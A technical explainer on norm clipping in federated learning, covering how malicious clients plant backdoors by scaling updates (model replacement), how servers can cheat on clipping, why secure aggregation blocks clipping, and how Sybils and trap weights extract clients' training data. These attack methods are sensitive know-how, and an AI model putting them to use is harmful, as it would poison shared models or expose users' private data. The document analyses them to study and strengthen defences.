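# Why norm clipping in federated learning depends on a trusted server, and what can replace that trust

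## What does norm clipping do in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server then combines the changes from all the clients it hears from. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced the name. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, Google uses the method in its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple uses it in its QuickType keyboard and in the classifier behind "Hey Siri". The survey distinguishes a cross-device setting, where a round of training typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices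 out of millions, from a cross-silo setting with perhaps 2 to 100 organisations.

Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the model in one round. The server measures the length of each client's vector of changes and shrinks the vector if it is too long. Clipping is one of the simplest defences against clients that try to sabotage the model, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, still lists it.

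### One round of training

A typical cross-device model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to train. In each round, the server picks some of the available clients, such as phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its local data, usually for many small steps, because computing on the phone takes fewer resources than communicating with the server. The client then subtracts the model it received from the trained model to get its update, a vector with one entry per parameter. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts the next round.

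Write w for the current model and u₁, …, uₙ for the updates of the n clients in the round. In the simplest version,

new w = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Real systems often multiply the average by a constant, the server's learning rate, and give more weight to clients with more training examples.

### Why a plain average is fragile

The server sees neither the clients' data nor their training, so a malicious client can send any vector. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single malicious participant can make the result equal any vector it chooses. For example, to make the average of n updates equal U, the attacker sends n × U minus the sum of the other updates. The other updates then cancel, and dividing by n leaves U.

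Suppose ten clients train a model with two parameters. The first parameter affects the model's ordinary task, and the second affects a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. Nine honest clients each send the update (1, 0). The attacker controls the tenth client and wants the average update to be (1, 2). If the attacker sends (1, 2), the average is (1, 0.2), which contains only a tenth of the intended backdoor change. If the attacker instead sends 10 × (1, 2) − 9 × (1, 0) = (1, 20), the average is exactly (1, 2), so the model receives the full backdoor change along with the honest clients' update.

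That calculation requires the other clients' updates, which a real attacker would rarely have. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that the attacker can do without them. One of the paper's backdoors made an image classifier label green cars as birds while still classifying other pictures correctly. The attacker first trains a model X with this behaviour. Late in the joint model's training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the attacker treats their sum as zero. The attacker then sends the difference between X and the current joint model, multiplied by the number the server will divide it by when averaging. The new joint model ends up close to X.

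Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. They used a multiplier of 100 in both of their main experiments. An attacker who does not know the right value can raise it each round and check whether the model the server sends back contains the backdoor. One submission was enough to plant the backdoor. An attacker who trained on the same poisoned data but skipped the multiplication failed to plant it in a single round, because averaging diluted the update.

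### The clipping rule and its limit

Scaling leaves an obvious trace. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries; in the example the honest updates have norm 1 and the malicious one has norm 20. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, began with the natural response, a server that ignores every update whose norm exceeds some threshold M. They then granted the attacker knowledge of M. An attacker with that knowledge never sends anything longer than M, the server never rejects its updates, and the threshold ends up doing one thing only, which is to hold malicious updates to norm M. A server that shortens long updates to M achieves the same. So Sun and colleagues treat rejecting and clipping as equivalent and write the defence as a clipping rule:

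clip(u) = u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M)

Here ‖u‖ is the norm of u. If it is at most M, the denominator is 1 and the update passes unchanged. If it is larger, the division leaves a vector of norm exactly M that points in the same direction as before. (The formula in the paper adds up the clipped updates without dividing by their number, although the paper's own description of a training round uses an average. The average is the version that matters here.)

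Clipping and rejection are equivalent only in the worst case. If an attacker guesses M wrongly and sends an update that is too long, rejection is stronger because it discards the whole update. Clipping is much better for an honest client with unusual data and a long update, because the update still moves the model in the client's direction, but by less. This difference matters in practice because reaching people with unusual data is a large part of the purpose of federated learning.

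With M = 2, the malicious update (1, 20) shrinks to roughly (0.1, 2), and the average of all ten updates is about (0.91, 0.2). The backdoor parameter moves by 0.2 instead of 2, the same as if the attacker had sent the unscaled update (1, 2) to a server with no defence. Clipping therefore removes the advantage of scaling, but the malicious update still contributes to the average.

The general limit follows in two steps. Suppose f of the n clients are malicious. Their part of the average is the sum of their clipped updates divided by n. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, and each of these lengths is at most M, so

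length of the malicious part ≤ (M + M + … + M) / n = fM/n

with f terms in the bracket. The attackers reach this limit when they all send updates of norm M in the same direction. In the example f = 1, M = 2 and n = 10, which gives the 0.2 above. Had the same clients behaved honestly, they would have contributed something useful, and that is now missing as well, so the gap between the actual average and the one with everybody honest can be as large as 2fM/n.

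This derivation assumes that the server weights all clients equally. The averaging rule that Sun and colleagues start from weights clients by their number of training examples, so the limit becomes M times the malicious clients' share of the total weight. A client that reports its own example count could inflate that share unless the server caps the weights. The limit also applies to only one round. Attackers who take part in T rounds can push the model T times as far in the same direction, and only the honest clients' updates counteract this. Clipping also doesn't limit f, so an adversary can raise it by registering many fake clients, known as Sybils, without any update exceeding M.

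The malicious share of the average can also be large even when fM/n is small. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) reports that as the model converges, honest updates become shorter than the bound, while malicious ones stay at it. If the nine honest clients in the example had updates of norm 0.1, together they could move the average by at most 0.09, less than half as far as the single attacker can.

This makes M hard to choose, because a bound low enough to limit attackers can also shorten honest updates and distort what the model learns. Sun and colleagues tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10 in their handwriting experiments, where nine in ten honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. A fixed bound may suit one phase of training but not another, and *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) warns that a constant threshold can make the final system less useful. FLAME, a defence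 described in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), sets the bound at the median norm.

### The same bound as a privacy tool

Clipping had another use in federated learning before Sun and colleagues studied it as a defence against backdoors. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, wanted to train a next-word predictor without letting anybody who examined the finished model work out what a particular person had typed. They used differential privacy, which puts a number on this. Let d and d′ be two collections of training data that differ only in that one of them lacks everything from one user. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

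Pr[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both small, the probability of training any given model is almost the same whether or not the user took part, so the model can reveal almost nothing about that user.

To achieve this, the training procedure adds enough random noise to each round's average to mask any one user's contribution. Without clipping, no amount of noise is guaranteed to be enough, because an update can be any length. With clipping and a fixed n to divide by, one user can shift the average by at most M/n, so noise proportional to M/n is enough. This is the earlier limit fM/n with f = 1, applied to an honest client whose influence the noise must hide. McMahan and colleagues also cap the weight of users with many examples at 1, so the bound still holds when the average is weighted.

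On a dataset of 763,430 users, the private model matched the ordinary model's accuracy of 17.5% with a meaningful privacy guarantee (ε = 4.6, δ = 10⁻⁹). However, it needed about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly sixty times the computation.

The two uses differ in who can do the clipping. An honest client wants to protect its privacy, so it can be relied on to clip its own update, as clients do in the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues. Client-side clipping does not defend against malicious clients, because an attacker would skip the step. Someone else has to enforce the bound, and in the basic version the server does this.

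Sun and colleagues use a hybrid of the two. They clip updates and then add a little Gaussian noise, using experiments to find just enough to disturb a backdoor, and call the result "weak" differential privacy. The name is slightly misleading, since they say privacy is not their aim. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, explain why it offers no meaningful privacy. Privacy losses accumulate over training, and under the basic rule, the ε of a whole run is the sum of the ε values of its rounds. The weak variant doesn't account for this, and its total ε becomes very large. Clipping alone does even less for privacy, since the server can still read every update.

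### Honest, semi-honest and malicious servers

A client's update reveals less than the data behind it, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that someone who knows the update and the previous model can sometimes infer one of the client's training examples. Clients' privacy therefore depends partly on what kind of server receives the updates.

An honest server follows the agreed protocol and makes no other use of what it receives. A semi-honest server, which many papers call "honest-but-curious", also follows the protocol but studies the incoming messages to learn what it can about the clients. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) defines a malicious adversary as one that may deviate from the protocol arbitrarily, by modifying, replaying or removing messages. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) adds deviations specific to a server, such as altering the model parameters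 that clients receive or changing the model's architecture.

These types of server differ in how far clients can trust them, and that trust has two parts. Naseri and colleagues point out that when the server clips the updates and adds the noise, participants must trust it with their updates and trust it to do the computation correctly. We can call the first confidentiality trust, which is reliance on a party not to misuse the updates it can read, and the second integrity trust, which is reliance on it to compute what it promised. An honest server deserves both, a semi-honest server deserves only integrity trust, and a malicious server deserves neither. Naseri and colleagues also make the fair point that even both kinds together ask less of clients than handing over the raw data would.

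Plain norm clipping requires both kinds of trust. The server has to read each update to measure its norm, then shorten the long ones and average the results as agreed. Research on malicious clients mostly assumes that the server does the second part correctly. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues study an attacker who controls some of the clients but not how the server combines their updates. The limit fM/n depends on the same assumption, because it describes the average that the server is supposed to compute.

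## Why does plain norm clipping depend on an honest server?

The limit fM/n holds only if someone shortens the long updates, including those whose senders don't want them shortened. In the plain design, only the server can do that. This is easy to miss because papers that use clipping for privacy can be vague about who does the clipping, which often doesn't matter for their purpose.

### Who can apply the rule

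A malicious client would skip any clipping step it was asked to perform. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who fully controls a device can change its update completely.

An attacker with less control might feed mislabelled photographs to an official app without being able to alter the app. Clipping inside the app would still apply to this attacker's updates, so the limit fM/n would hold. Naseri and colleagues draw the same distinction for noise that clients add to their own updates. The noise works against an adversary who cannot modify the algorithm on the device, but a fully malicious client can skip adding the noise, which in their experiments could even strengthen the backdoor.

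Another client can't do the clipping in the plain design, because clients exchange messages only with the server. Even if clients could reach one another, the others would have to trust the checking client to read their updates and to apply the rule truthfully, just as they trusted the server.

The server has to do the clipping, so clients must trust it to keep their updates confidential when it measures them and to clip and average them correctly.

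*Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) has each client report the norm of its own update, so the server does not measure it. The server divides each update by max(1, reported norm / S), where the bound S is the median of the reported norms. In the running example from the previous section, nine honest clients send (1, 0) and report a norm of 1, so S is 1. If an attacker sends (1, 20) and also reports a norm of 1, the server divides that update by 1 and adds it at full length.

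This is not really a flaw in the paper, because Geyer and colleagues wanted to hide whether a client had taken part in training, not to defend against clients who lie. Their server could also fix the problem easily by measuring the update itself, but only because it can read the update.

### Clipping for privacy and clipping for robustness

The two uses of clipping are easy to confuse, as the paper by Naseri and colleagues shows. In their text, the server clips the participants' updates, sums them and adds noise. But in their pseudocode for the same method, each participant clips inside its own training routine, and a comment marks the returned update as already clipped. The mismatch probably comes from the two papers they cite for the method, because McMahan and colleagues clip on the client and Geyer and colleagues clip on the server.

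An honest client's privacy hardly depends on whether other clients clip their updates. If the client clips its own update to norm M, its presence moves the average by at most M/n, whatever the others send. An attacker who skips clipping gives up only its own privacy protection.

The figure M/n applies only when the server always divides by the same n. McMahan and colleagues also analyse an average that divides by the total weight of the clients who take part, with a minimum value for the divisor. Their privacy bound for that version holds only if every client's update is within the norm bound. Suppose one of nine clients is an attacker who sends an update of norm 1,000, which contributes a vector of norm about 111 to the average. If another honest client joins, the server divides by ten and the norm of that contribution falls to 100. The newcomer has shifted the average by about 11, even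 though its own update is within the norm bound. With M = 2 and a minimum divisor of nine, the noise is sized to hide a shift of at most 0.44.

For robustness, by contrast, the malicious updates are the ones that must be clipped. The limit fM/n depends on the norms of those f updates, so honest clients don't help enforce it by clipping their own.

Papers written for one purpose can mislead a reader who has the other in mind. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a method for converting tables of data into images, uses clipping to hide whether an institution took part in training. Its description of a training round has the server summing clipped updates, but does not specify who clips them. Either answer would serve the paper's purpose. Someone hoping to restrain a hostile institution would need to know. (The paper also gives S as the most that one client can change the sum, even by swapping its update for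 a different one. For a swap the right figure is 2S, because the update can go from norm S in one direction to norm S in the opposite direction.)

Flower, a software framework for federated learning, lets developers clip updates on either the server or the clients. Its guide, *Use Differential Privacy*, describes the choice as an engineering trade-off. Server-side clipping applies the same rule to every client but requires more computation on the server. Client-side clipping avoids that extra computation but gives the server less control. This framing is fair if every client is honest. If some are dishonest, client-side clipping leaves the server without control over the clients the bound is meant to restrain.

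Client-side clipping lets an honest client know how long its own update is. In Flower's version, the server sends the bound to the selected clients every round, and a client can refuse to take part if the bound is larger than the one the server has published. The client still depends on the server to add the noise.

### What a dishonest server can do

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, list what a malicious server can do. It can publish a result that does not match the updates it received, change thresholds and other intermediate values, or omit, re-weight and replace what clients sent. *PRoVeFL* (2026), which also allows for malicious servers, adds the possibility that they send clients an incorrect model. Applied to norm clipping, this gives a malicious server at least five options:

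- It can skip the clipping for everybody.
- It can apply the agreed M to most clients and a larger one to a client it favours.
- It can drop some updates, or count one update several times. Every copy has a norm of at most M, yet the client behind it exceeds its share. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the privacy version of this problem, in which an operator submits copies of one person's data as if they came from many people and the noise is then too small.
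- It can add updates from Sybils of its own.
- It can ignore the updates altogether and publish a model of its own, or give different clients different models.

A dishonest server can therefore insert a backdoor without a malicious client. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which presents a system for collecting private statistics, explains why this problem persists even in many protocols that hide individual updates from the server. When a single server produces the final result, an attacker who corrupts that server can make it output any value.

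### What a client can detect

A client receives no record of the clipping. If it receives the new model and kept the old one, it can subtract the old from the new to find the average update. But a phone that trains in one round may not receive the next round's model. Suppose a client does see the average v and knows n and M. Suppose also that its own update u has norm at most M, and that the server weights clients equally and adds no noise. How much of the clipping can the client check?

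The following derivation does not come from any of the papers named here, but it needs only the fact behind fM/n, that a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. If the server was honest, then n × v is the sum of all the clipped updates. Subtracting u leaves the sum of the other n − 1, each with norm at most M. So an honest server always satisfies

‖nv − u‖ ≤ (n − 1)M

If the inequality fails, the server has broken the rule or misreported n or M, but if it holds, the client has learned very little. Let s = nv − u, and suppose each of the other clients had sent s/(n − 1). Each of those updates would have had norm at most M, and an honest server would have published exactly v. Every average that passes the test is therefore consistent with an honest server, so no sharper test is possible for a client that knows only u, v, n and M.

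In the running example, n is 10, M is 2, nine honest clients send (1, 0) and the attacker sends (1, 20). An honest client can compute 10v − (1, 0) and compare its length with the limit, 9 × 2 = 18.

| What the server does | Average it publishes | Length of 10v − u (limit 18) | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips every update at 2, as agreed | (0.91, 0.20) | 8.3 | Pass |
| Clips nothing | (1.00, 2.00) | 21.9 | Fail |
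| Clips the attacker at 15 and everybody else at 2 | (0.97, 1.50) | 17.3 | Pass |
| Drops eight honest updates, including this client's, and averages the other two after clipping | (0.55, 1.00) | 11.0 | Pass |
| Ignores every update and publishes a value of its own | (0.00, 1.70) | 17.0 | Pass |

The client can detect only a server that doesn't clip at all, and a server that knows about the test would avoid that. If the server secretly clips the attacker's update to a norm of 15, the backdoor parameter moves by 1.5 instead of 0.2, and the client has no proof that anything is wrong. The other nine clients could each have sent roughly (0.97, 1.66), which has a norm of 1.93. The client might find that odd, since training on its own data didn't change the second parameter, but clients' data differ, and they train together to learn from data that they don't each have.

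The client cannot tell whether the server included its update. If the server averages only two of ten updates, the result is the same as if it had averaged ten updates with each of those two counted five times, and it easily passes the test.

In general, the test leaves the server about as much freedom as n − 1 colluding clients would have under honest clipping. The average can be anywhere within (n − 1)M/n of u/n, which is almost M for large n. Adding honest clients dilutes the influence of a fixed number of attackers under honest clipping, but it doesn't restrain a dishonest server that only has to pass this test.

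The server could cheat by a wide margin at realistic values too. Sun and colleagues used 30 clients per round. Take M = 3 and suppose that every honest update has a norm of at most 2, as most updates did in their experiments. The 28 other honest clients then account for at most 56 of the permitted 29 × 3 = 87, so the server could admit a malicious update of norm 31, more than ten times the agreed bound, and no honest client's test would fail. Even secretly using a bound of 5 for one client could be enough, since in their experiments a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and a bound of 5 did not.

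Clients can get a tighter limit by pooling their updates. If k clients subtract the sum of their updates from nv, the limit falls to (n − k)M. With all nine honest clients in the example, it falls to 2, so they would catch a server that let the attacker send 15. However, they would have to show one another their updates, or at least share a sum, and a malicious member could lie about what it had sent. Any noise the server adds for privacy also makes the comparison less exact.

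### When the server has a reason to enforce the bound

Recent defences still rely on an honest server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes that the server runs in a trusted and secure environment, and *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) assumes an honest server. Even some protocols that hide updates from the server rely on its honesty. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) guarantees that malicious clients cannot disrupt the sum, but only when the server follows the protocol.

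*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues explicitly for the assumption. Its system checks hidden updates against a public rule, such as a norm bound, and treats the server as malicious for privacy but honest for integrity. The paper considers two ways a server could cheat on integrity. It could reject a valid update from an honest client or accept an invalid one from a malicious client. The paper argues that its protocol rules out the rejection. It sees no need to prevent the server from accepting an invalid update, because doing so would defeat the server's own aim of keeping bad updates out.

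The part about incentives is reasonable. A company that trains a model on its own servers for its own product gains nothing by letting strangers plant backdoors in it. *Distributed HDMM* likewise reports that people often consider this threat model a good match for practice, where a large company collects statistics from its customers. But the two cases in *EIFFeL* cover only which updates enter the sum, and leave out a server that computes the right sum and then publishes something else. The argument also assumes that whoever controls the server owns the model and suffers if the model is bad, which isn't true in several common situations.

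The simplest case is a compromised server. The owner's incentives don't protect against an intruder or a dishonest employee. Eichner and colleagues treat the people who write and run the server's software as potential adversaries, and they consider mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. A bug that disables clipping affects the model in the same way as an attack that does so.

Outsourcing separates the owner from the operator. Eichner and colleagues consider a platform that runs on hardware belonging to a third party such as Amazon or Google, whose staff could try to run different software from what the owner intended. The separation can be wider in the cross-silo setting. *PRoVeFL* is intended for clients that are healthcare and financial institutions. If several hospitals hire an outside company to run the server, the hospitals bear most of the harm from a bad model. If one of several competing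 banks runs it, that bank might want its own updates to count for more than the others'.

The assumption matters to clients whenever they use the finished model, even if the server's owner uses it too. Lesaignoux and colleagues define the adversary's goal as getting honest clients to accept a model that performs badly or has a malicious bias. A hospital that relies on the model for diagnosis has a direct interest in whether the server enforced M, but it can hardly check, as the table shows.

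The incentive argument is weaker when clipping supports a privacy promise, because the owner may gain by cheating. Clipping and noise make a model less accurate or increase the resources needed to train it. Geyer and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 clients and reached 97% accuracy without privacy protection. With protection, accuracy was 78%, because the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, while the unprotected model trained for 380. With 10,000 clients, the private model reached 96%. A provider with few clients could therefore get a noticeably better model by raising the clipping bound M without raising the noise to match, by adding less noise, or by continuing to train after the budget ran out. If noise is sized for M = 2 and the server lets through an honest client's update of norm 20, the noise is ten times too small to give that client the promised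 protection.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner et al., 2024) reports that Google has trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees assume that the server honestly adds noise to the combined updates. That assumption is not evidence that Google does otherwise. But Daly and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge that current systems offer little way to verify what the server computes, which limits how far users or outside auditors can confirm the guarantees.

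## Why can a server not clip updates it cannot see?

In the plain design, the server reads every update, and clients have good reasons not to want that. The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. But the server then can't tell which updates are too long, so it can't clip them.

### What a server can read from an update

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) warn that a phone's latest update sometimes reveals individual words its owner has typed. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) describe one way this happens. A language model has a row of parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In some models, training on a message changes only the input rows of the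 tokens in that message, so anyone who sees which rows changed has a list of the words. Other models use the same rows to predict the next token, so training changes almost every row and makes the words harder to identify.

Images can leak even more directly. Suppose the first layer of a model contains a neuron that computes w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values and w and b are parameters. Write g for the derivative of the training error with respect to that result. By the chain rule,

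gradient for w = g × x

gradient for b = g

Dividing the first line by the second gives x, the image itself. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains that if the client trains for exactly one ordinary step, its update is the gradient times a constant. That constant cancels in the division. Clipping the update wouldn't hide the image, because it also multiplies both lines by the same number.

In practice a client trains on several images at once, so the division returns a blend of them. It also often trains for several steps, which makes the update differ from a scaled gradient. A malicious server can reduce the blending by choosing the model's parameters. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) does this with "trap weights", which make each neuron respond to only a few images.

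A semi-honest server can't alter the model, but it can still recover a lot of the clients' text. *DAGER*, published in 2024, was the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly. According to Shrikanth and colleagues, it handles up to 128 sentences but fails once the number of tokens approaches the width of the model's internal vectors, which is 768 in one small model they tested. *TIGER* (2026), another attack on text, also assumes a semi-honest server, because tampering with the model can extract more but clients who audit the model might notice.

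### How secure aggregation hides the updates

The server needs only the average of the updates to train the model. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates. The masks hide each update and cancel out in the sum.

Suppose three clients train a model with one parameter, and their updates are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5. The protocol works with whole numbers, so the clients express their updates in tenths, as 2, 3 and 25. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, with 129 becoming 29 and −21 becoming 79. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99. The lower-numbered client adds it to its update, and the other client subtracts it. In this example, clients 1 and 2 agree on 41, clients 1 and 3 on 86, and clients 2 and 3 on 17.

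| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 41 + 86 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 | − 41 + 17 | 79 |
| 3 | 25 | − 86 − 17 | 22 |

The messages add up to 130, which wraps to 30, so the server learns only that the updates sum to 3.0. If all three updates had been 10, masks of 33, 86 and 2 would have produced the same messages. For any three updates that sum to 30, exactly 100 sets of masks fit these messages, because choosing the first mask fixes the other two. The server therefore can't use the messages to favor one set of updates with that sum over another.

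A real update may have millions of entries, and each needs its own mask. Sending the masks between clients would use too much bandwidth, so each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a full set of masks. Clients exchange public keys through the server, and each pair uses them to compute a seed that the server can't work out.

If client 3's phone disconnects after the other clients have included masks for it, those masks stay in the sum. Each client therefore splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the clients beforehand. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives an example with three clients where any two shares are enough, so the protocol tolerates one dropout and one curious client. When a client drops out, the remaining clients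 send the server their shares of its key, and the server removes the leftover masks.

This repair creates a risk if client 3 was only slow, because its message may arrive after the server has rebuilt its masks. The server could then subtract the masks and read the update. A malicious server could also obtain the masks by falsely reporting a dropout. Each client therefore adds a personal mask to its update and distributes shares of the seed for that mask too. The other clients reveal the shares needed to remove a client's pairwise masks if it has dropped out, or its personal mask if it is still present. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client.

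Bonawitz and colleagues also describe a version for malicious servers, in which clients sign their messages and confirm that they all received the same list of clients that had not dropped out. The communication overhead is modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per client, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. However, both versions protect only confidentiality, so a malicious server can still publish a false sum.

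### Why the sum is not enough

With a single parameter, the norm of an update is its absolute value. If the norm bound M is 1, correct clipping would cut client 3's update from 2.5 to 1.0 and leave the others alone, giving a sum of 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5. If each of the three clients had instead sent 1.0, clipping would have changed nothing and the sum would have been 3.0. The server has the same unclipped sum, 3.0, in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the clipped sum should be 1.5 or 3.0.

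The general reason is that clipping is non-linear. A linear operation gives the same answer whether it comes before or after the addition. Doubling every update, for example, doubles the sum, so a server that wants doubled updates can simply double the sum. Clipping shrinks each update by a factor that depends on that update's own length, and in general

clip(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ≠ clip(u₁) + clip(u₂) + … + clip(uₙ)

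The server also cannot clip the masked messages. Their size is random, so it does not indicate the size of the updates, and shrinking one message would leave part of its masks in the sum.

The server can clip the sum, but it is hard to choose the bound. The natural choice is nM, the longest sum that n honest clients could produce. Here nM is 3, so the sum of 3.0 is not clipped. A bound of 1.5 happens to give the right answer in this case, but it would wrongly halve the sum if all three clients had sent 1.0.

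Clipping the sum at nM keeps the average within M, but when few clients are malicious, this bound is far looser than the limit of fM/n that clipping each update places on their part of the average. Clipping the sum also shrinks the honest updates along with the malicious one. Suppose client 3 sends 9.5 instead of 2.5. The sum is 10, and the server scales it down to 3, but client 3 still accounts for 95% of it. If each update were clipped separately, client 3's share would be 1.0 out of 1.5, or two thirds.

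A server could request separate sums from smaller groups of clients to narrow down where a long update came from, but a sum over fewer clients reveals more about each client's update.

### Why the sum needs noise

Shrikanth and colleagues show how much text an attacker can recover from a small group. Their attacker is another client that follows the protocol. It compares the model before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution. A server running secure aggregation obtains the same kind of information, so it could attempt the same attack.

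The attacker assembles likely sentences and checks whether the average contains the gradient each one would produce. It then subtracts the confirmed sentences' contributions, which exposes fainter ones, and searches again. In one test, four clients each trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 32 film-review sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, 51 in the first pass and 49 in later passes.

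The success rate fell to about 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero in much larger sums, so a round with thousands of phones should be much safer than one with four hospitals. The full attack also works only on models with a particular internal layout. A reduced version never recovered more than ten sentences exactly in any test on GPT-2, an older model with a different layout. In a test on e-mails of up to 64 tokens, a fifth of the sentences the attacker accepted were wrong, although the abstract gives precision as 100%.

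Clipping made no difference to the attack, but Gaussian noise stopped it at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tried. So someone has to add noise, and if the server does it, the clients must trust the server again.

### Letting clients do the clipping

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, give both jobs to the clients. Their method is a form of distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a little noise and the total protects everybody. Before secure aggregation begins, each client does the following:

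1. It clips its own update to an agreed norm.
2. It applies a rotation that all clients share, which spreads the update's length evenly over its entries so that no single entry is very large.
3. It rounds each entry to a whole number at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise.
4. It adds random whole-number noise, reduces the result modulo m, and passes it to the secure aggregation protocol.

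The server receives the noisy sum and reverses the rotation. If n clients each add noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about √n × σ, because independent variances add. With 100 clients, the noise in the sum is ten times what one client added, so each client can add a tenth of the noise it would need to protect itself alone. In experiments, the method used 16 bits or fewer per entry and was nearly as accurate as having a trusted server add the noise.

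Only clients that Kairouz and colleagues call trustworthy count toward the privacy guarantee. If 75 of the 100 clients add no noise, the standard deviation of the total noise halves and the bound on privacy loss roughly doubles for the other 25. So a client can clip its own update, but it depends on the others for most of the noise that protects it.

The arrangement is much weaker for robustness, because the masks hide whether a client has clipped. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters it likes, because secure aggregation hides each client's model. The scaling attack from plain averaging then works again, and the server has to trust that clients' norms are within the limit unless they also prove something about their hidden updates.

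Modular arithmetic limits the sum but doesn't protect the server from large updates. With a modulus of 100, the sum can take only 100 values. To allow for negative updates, suppose the server keeps 0 to 50 as they are, reads 51 to 99 as −49 to −1, and then divides by 10. Clients 1 and 2 contribute 5 between them. If client 3 contributes 45, the sum is 50, which the server reads as 5.0. If client 3 contributes 46, the sum is 51, which the server reads as −4.9, so one extra step changes the result from the largest possible positive value to the most negative one.

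An attacker who knows the sum of the other updates can produce any result from −4.9 to 5.0. If M were enforced at 1, the result would have to lie between −0.5 and 1.5. An attacker who doesn't know the other updates can guess that they nearly cancel out, as in model replacement, or send random numbers and ruin the round.

Designers normally prevent accidental wrap-around by limiting the size of each entry so that the sum over all n clients fits within the modulus. But each client applies that limit to itself, and a client that ignores it can use the whole range. With 1,000 clients, one attacker can move an entry about 1,000 times as far as the limit allows, which is also the multiplier that model replacement needs when the server divides by 1,000. The server may notice if the length of the sum exceeds nM by more than the noise would explain, but it can't tell which client was responsible.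 Its only safe response is to discard the whole round, and an attacker could force it to do that repeatedly.

### When the other clients are fake

Secure aggregation hides an update among other updates, on the assumption that the others come from real people. Boenisch and colleagues describe a malicious server that breaks this assumption by selecting one target and filling the rest of the round with Sybils, fake clients that send zeros. The sum is then the target's update, protected only by the small amount of noise the target added. Because the server also sent out a model with trap weights, it can extract images from this update using the division described earlier.

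In a simulated round with 50 participants, each holding 20 small photographs, the server could isolate 86.7% of the target's images when all the other participants were Sybils. (This figure is from the paper's results table; its text gives 95%.) The share fell to 40% when ten participants were honest and to zero when 40 were.

An isolated image may still be too noisy to recognise, and Boenisch and colleagues leave open how clear a reconstruction must be to count as a breach. But trap weights can make the same image appear in the gradients of many neurons, and averaging those copies removes some of the noise. Clipping doesn't reliably prevent reconstruction, because it limits the norm of the whole update. One neuron can still have a large gradient, and so a clear image, while the update stays within the bound.

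The attack needs a server that can enrol devices and choose who takes part. A large provider can plausibly do both. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once put 189 Sybil devices into the training of the Gboard keyboard for a research project. They do not claim to have broken the cryptography. They advise users to take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves without relying on anyone else, which makes the model less accurate. *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly and colleagues, describes defending secure aggregation against a provider's Sybils as an open problem.

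### How far Google trusted its server

Before moving Gboard training to secure hardware, Google combined secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google did this because the server was untrusted and could directly access whatever clients uploaded.

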